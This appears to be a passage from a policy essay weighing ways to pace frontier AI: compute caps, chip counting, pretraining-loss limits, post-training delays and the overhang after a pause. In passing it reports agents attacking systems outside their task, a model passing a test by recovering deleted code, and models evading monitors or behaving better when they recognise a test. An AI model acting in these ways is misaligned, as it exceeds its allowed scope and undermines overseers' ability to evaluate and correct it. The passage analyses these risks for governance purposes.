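Ord argues that inference scaling could undermine thresholds like these, because a developer can train a model below the line and make up the difference by letting it think longer. He worries about a 10^24 FLOP model thinking long enough to perform like a 10^27 one. Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply that each tenfold saving in training compute takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens, so closing that thousandfold gap would take 14³ to 25³, or about 2,700 to 16,000, times as many. The smaller model would probably stop improving before then, since scores in the study levelled off in every period.

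Longer thinking is also a worse substitute for training compute on some hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test.

A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would still hold back the best models, but it would need a safety margin, because a model trained at the cap may match the usual performance of a 10^25 FLOP model if users can pay for 25 times the usual number of tokens. The cap would lengthen the interval between model generations by ruling out larger training runs. It would also lengthen the cost lag wherever developers had to replace training with very long thinking.

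Distillation could weaken the cap further if developers used long thinking to produce training data for the next small model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place. Models are shrinking relative to the size the standard recipe recommends, and the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. But public data can't show whether companies have made this cycle work.

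Better algorithms are probably a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 cap in about two and a half years. To keep equally capable models out of reach, governments would have to lower the threshold regularly or limit research as well.

### Counting chips

An agreement on training compute also needs a way to catch cheating, and the obvious one is to find out who has the chips. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity:

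| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 |

If frontier models needed ever larger runs, inspectors could concentrate on a few enormous sites. Anthropic's disclosure means a developer can reach the frontier with fewer chips than outsiders had assumed, which makes that approach harder. Inspectors would be unlikely to miss 32,000 chips, but 320 would fit in part of an ordinary data centre.

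Inspectors can learn even less about any particular run from a chip count at a large company. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. On the same assumptions, a company with that many could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days using about a sixth of them. Inspectors would know that the company could train such a model, but not whether it had. They would need to see what the chips were doing, for instance through tamper-proof records of each job.

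Chip counts are more useful for limiting a company's total research than for limiting single training runs. Even when its final runs are small, a developer still needs compute to do experiments, generate synthetic data and run AI researchers. A limit on its total compute would therefore be harder to avoid than a limit on the size of one run.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it would still apply if a new method reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone.

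Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read the chain of thought. Developers would then set the next limit and milestone. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and how to look for flaws in the arguments that they are safe.

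The proposal is based on Pachocki's belief that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He concedes four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list: companies' losses are hard to compare, nobody can tell from a loss figure which dangers to test for, the figure leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

The problem of comparing loss across companies looks fixable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character instead removes this difference, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment to compare open-weight models. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily build a shared test set.

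Progress after pretraining is much harder to limit. If developers had agreed in early 2025 not to let loss fall below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit at 0.876. o3 would have complied at 0.902, even though it scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan used this case to show that a loss limit can stop the weaker model first.

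Ivanov found that open-weight models make about 52% of their progress at a fixed loss (interval 35% to 75%). If that held for closed models, a rough estimate is that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The gain that Anthropic's public models made every 51 days in 2026 would then take about 98 days (68 to 146 across the interval). The actual delay could be smaller, because a company that can't improve its pretraining will put more people and chips into RL.

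### Kaplan's other objections

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has two further drawbacks as a limit. One is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says the company could do this by changing how it trains the model or the format of the test.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z would give some of the correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that, but could miss something subtler. Suppose one punctuation mark makes up 1% of the tokens, and the developer teaches the model to give it 1/150 of its proper probability. The loss rises by

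0.01 × ln(150) ≈ 0.05

At OpenAI's recent pace, that would hide almost four months of progress, and a little later training might undo the change.

To catch a developer manipulating its model's loss, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to see what it could do. Even then, they might disagree about what counts as cheating, because a developer could have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim accepts that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a known test set, but still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

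Kaplan's remaining objection is that a loss limit would push developers toward RL, which may be more likely to produce a model with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a loss limit made companies rush to build many more environments, they would probably make more mistakes like the one that let Cursor's model pass by recovering deleted code.

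But better pretraining also has a disadvantage for oversight, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it out. A loss limit might therefore keep more of the reasoning readable, while more RL might make that reasoning more likely to be aimed at something bad. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could compare two equally capable models, one with better pretraining and the other with more RL, and count how often monitors catch each one misbehaving.

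Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall ability would have put o3 ahead of GPT-4.5, but a developer can measure it only after training the model. Loss gives an earlier warning because, before RL begins, it helps predict how strong a model will be.

A model's ability to evade monitoring most directly affects whether people can use the time they have. But this ability is difficult to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. Setting a limit on how much AI speeds up research is even harder. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a company could be well under or well over a twofold limit, depending on the estimation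 method.

### Delays after training

A mandatory delay between training and use would apply to a model regardless of where its abilities came from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and asks outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says AI's growing role in building its successors has drastically sped up progress since the summer. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, and fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

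Kaplan suggests combining his measures with Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a new model finishes training. The time gained would depend on what the developer is allowed to do with the model during that period. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 51 days and must wait 60 days before releasing each one. The first release comes 60 days late, but after that a new model still appears every 51 days. People get 60 days to examine each model before customers can use it, but to keep up they must finish examining one every 51 days, and they will sometimes have two to examine at once.

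If staff can use the model during the delay, the company can build its successor on the usual schedule. A delay before internal use would slow development more. If work on the next generation could not begin without the new model, a 30-day wait would lengthen a 51-day cycle to 81 days. In practice, staff would keep using the previous model, so the wait would add less than 30 days. It would still give people time to look for signs of sabotage before the model could act inside the company.

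Amodei's three-step plan begins with independent evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. This lets outsiders start work during training instead of after release, though it doesn't lengthen the window. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei says this would sometimes need government help for legal reasons. The last step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

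*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human involvement. Such limits would lengthen the interval between model generations as well as the time before release. They would have to restrict research inside companies, where outsiders currently see very little.

### The jump after a limit ends

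Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, because something builds up while the limit is in force:

| Limit | Time it would mainly lengthen | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Interval between generations | Training methods that developers have found but not used |
| Compute reallocation | Interval between generations | Chips that developers can move back to capabilities research |
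| Deployment delay | Time between training and use | Finished models more capable than those in use |

The kind of overhang affects who can exploit it. A thief can copy a training method or a finished model and use it on other chips, but chips that a company has assigned to safety research stay in its data centres. Moving chips to safety research therefore leaves thieves less to steal, although the company can quickly move them back.

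Giving capabilities research less compute also slows the search for new methods. If a developer cut that research from 64% of its compute to 16%, and only experiments lost compute, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would run at 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of its former speed. If AI researchers did nearly all the research and also lost three-quarters of their chips, the speed would fall to about 25%. Both figures assume that the formula is right about how much compute matters.

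A loss limit still lets researchers look for better methods, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that companies might spend the intervening time doing so. Larsen and colleagues would support Pachocki's proposal more strongly if it also limited this research. Even without that change, they expect the proposal to create a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because developers could keep using what they learned about later training.

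A simple example shows what a pause can gain. Suppose AI is 12 months from some dangerous ability at its present pace. Developers stop improving their models for six months, then spend one month applying whatever they discovered in the meantime:

| Research during the pause | Progress stored up | Dangerous ability arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | None | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Continues at half speed | 3 months' worth | Month 16 | 4 months |
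| Continues at full speed | 6 months' worth | Month 13 | 1 month |

Even in the bottom row, people get six months to study existing models and build better monitors, but they then have to deal with six months' worth of progress in a single month. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a pause harmful only if that later burst does more damage than the extra time prevents. If developers agreed to apply the stored discoveries at the old pace, the ability would arrive in month 18 even though research had never slowed.

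The pause looks much worse if the dangerous ability is closer. If it is only six months away and research continues at full speed, the pause delays it by only one month, from month 6 to month 7, and people lose the chance to examine the intermediate models that would have appeared. Unless they have used the pause to prepare for the stronger model, they may be less safe than if progress had been steady.

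Competitors outside the agreement can also reduce the time a pause gains. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so it might catch up if American companies paused for longer than that. Catching up might take more than three months, however, because Chinese developers could no longer train on the answers of newer American models.

Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause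 AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the project would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

The two sides disagree most about how long alignment will take, and evidence on that would also show when a pause could safely end. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. Under Pachocki's milestones, developers would at least have to say beforehand what evidence they would accept.
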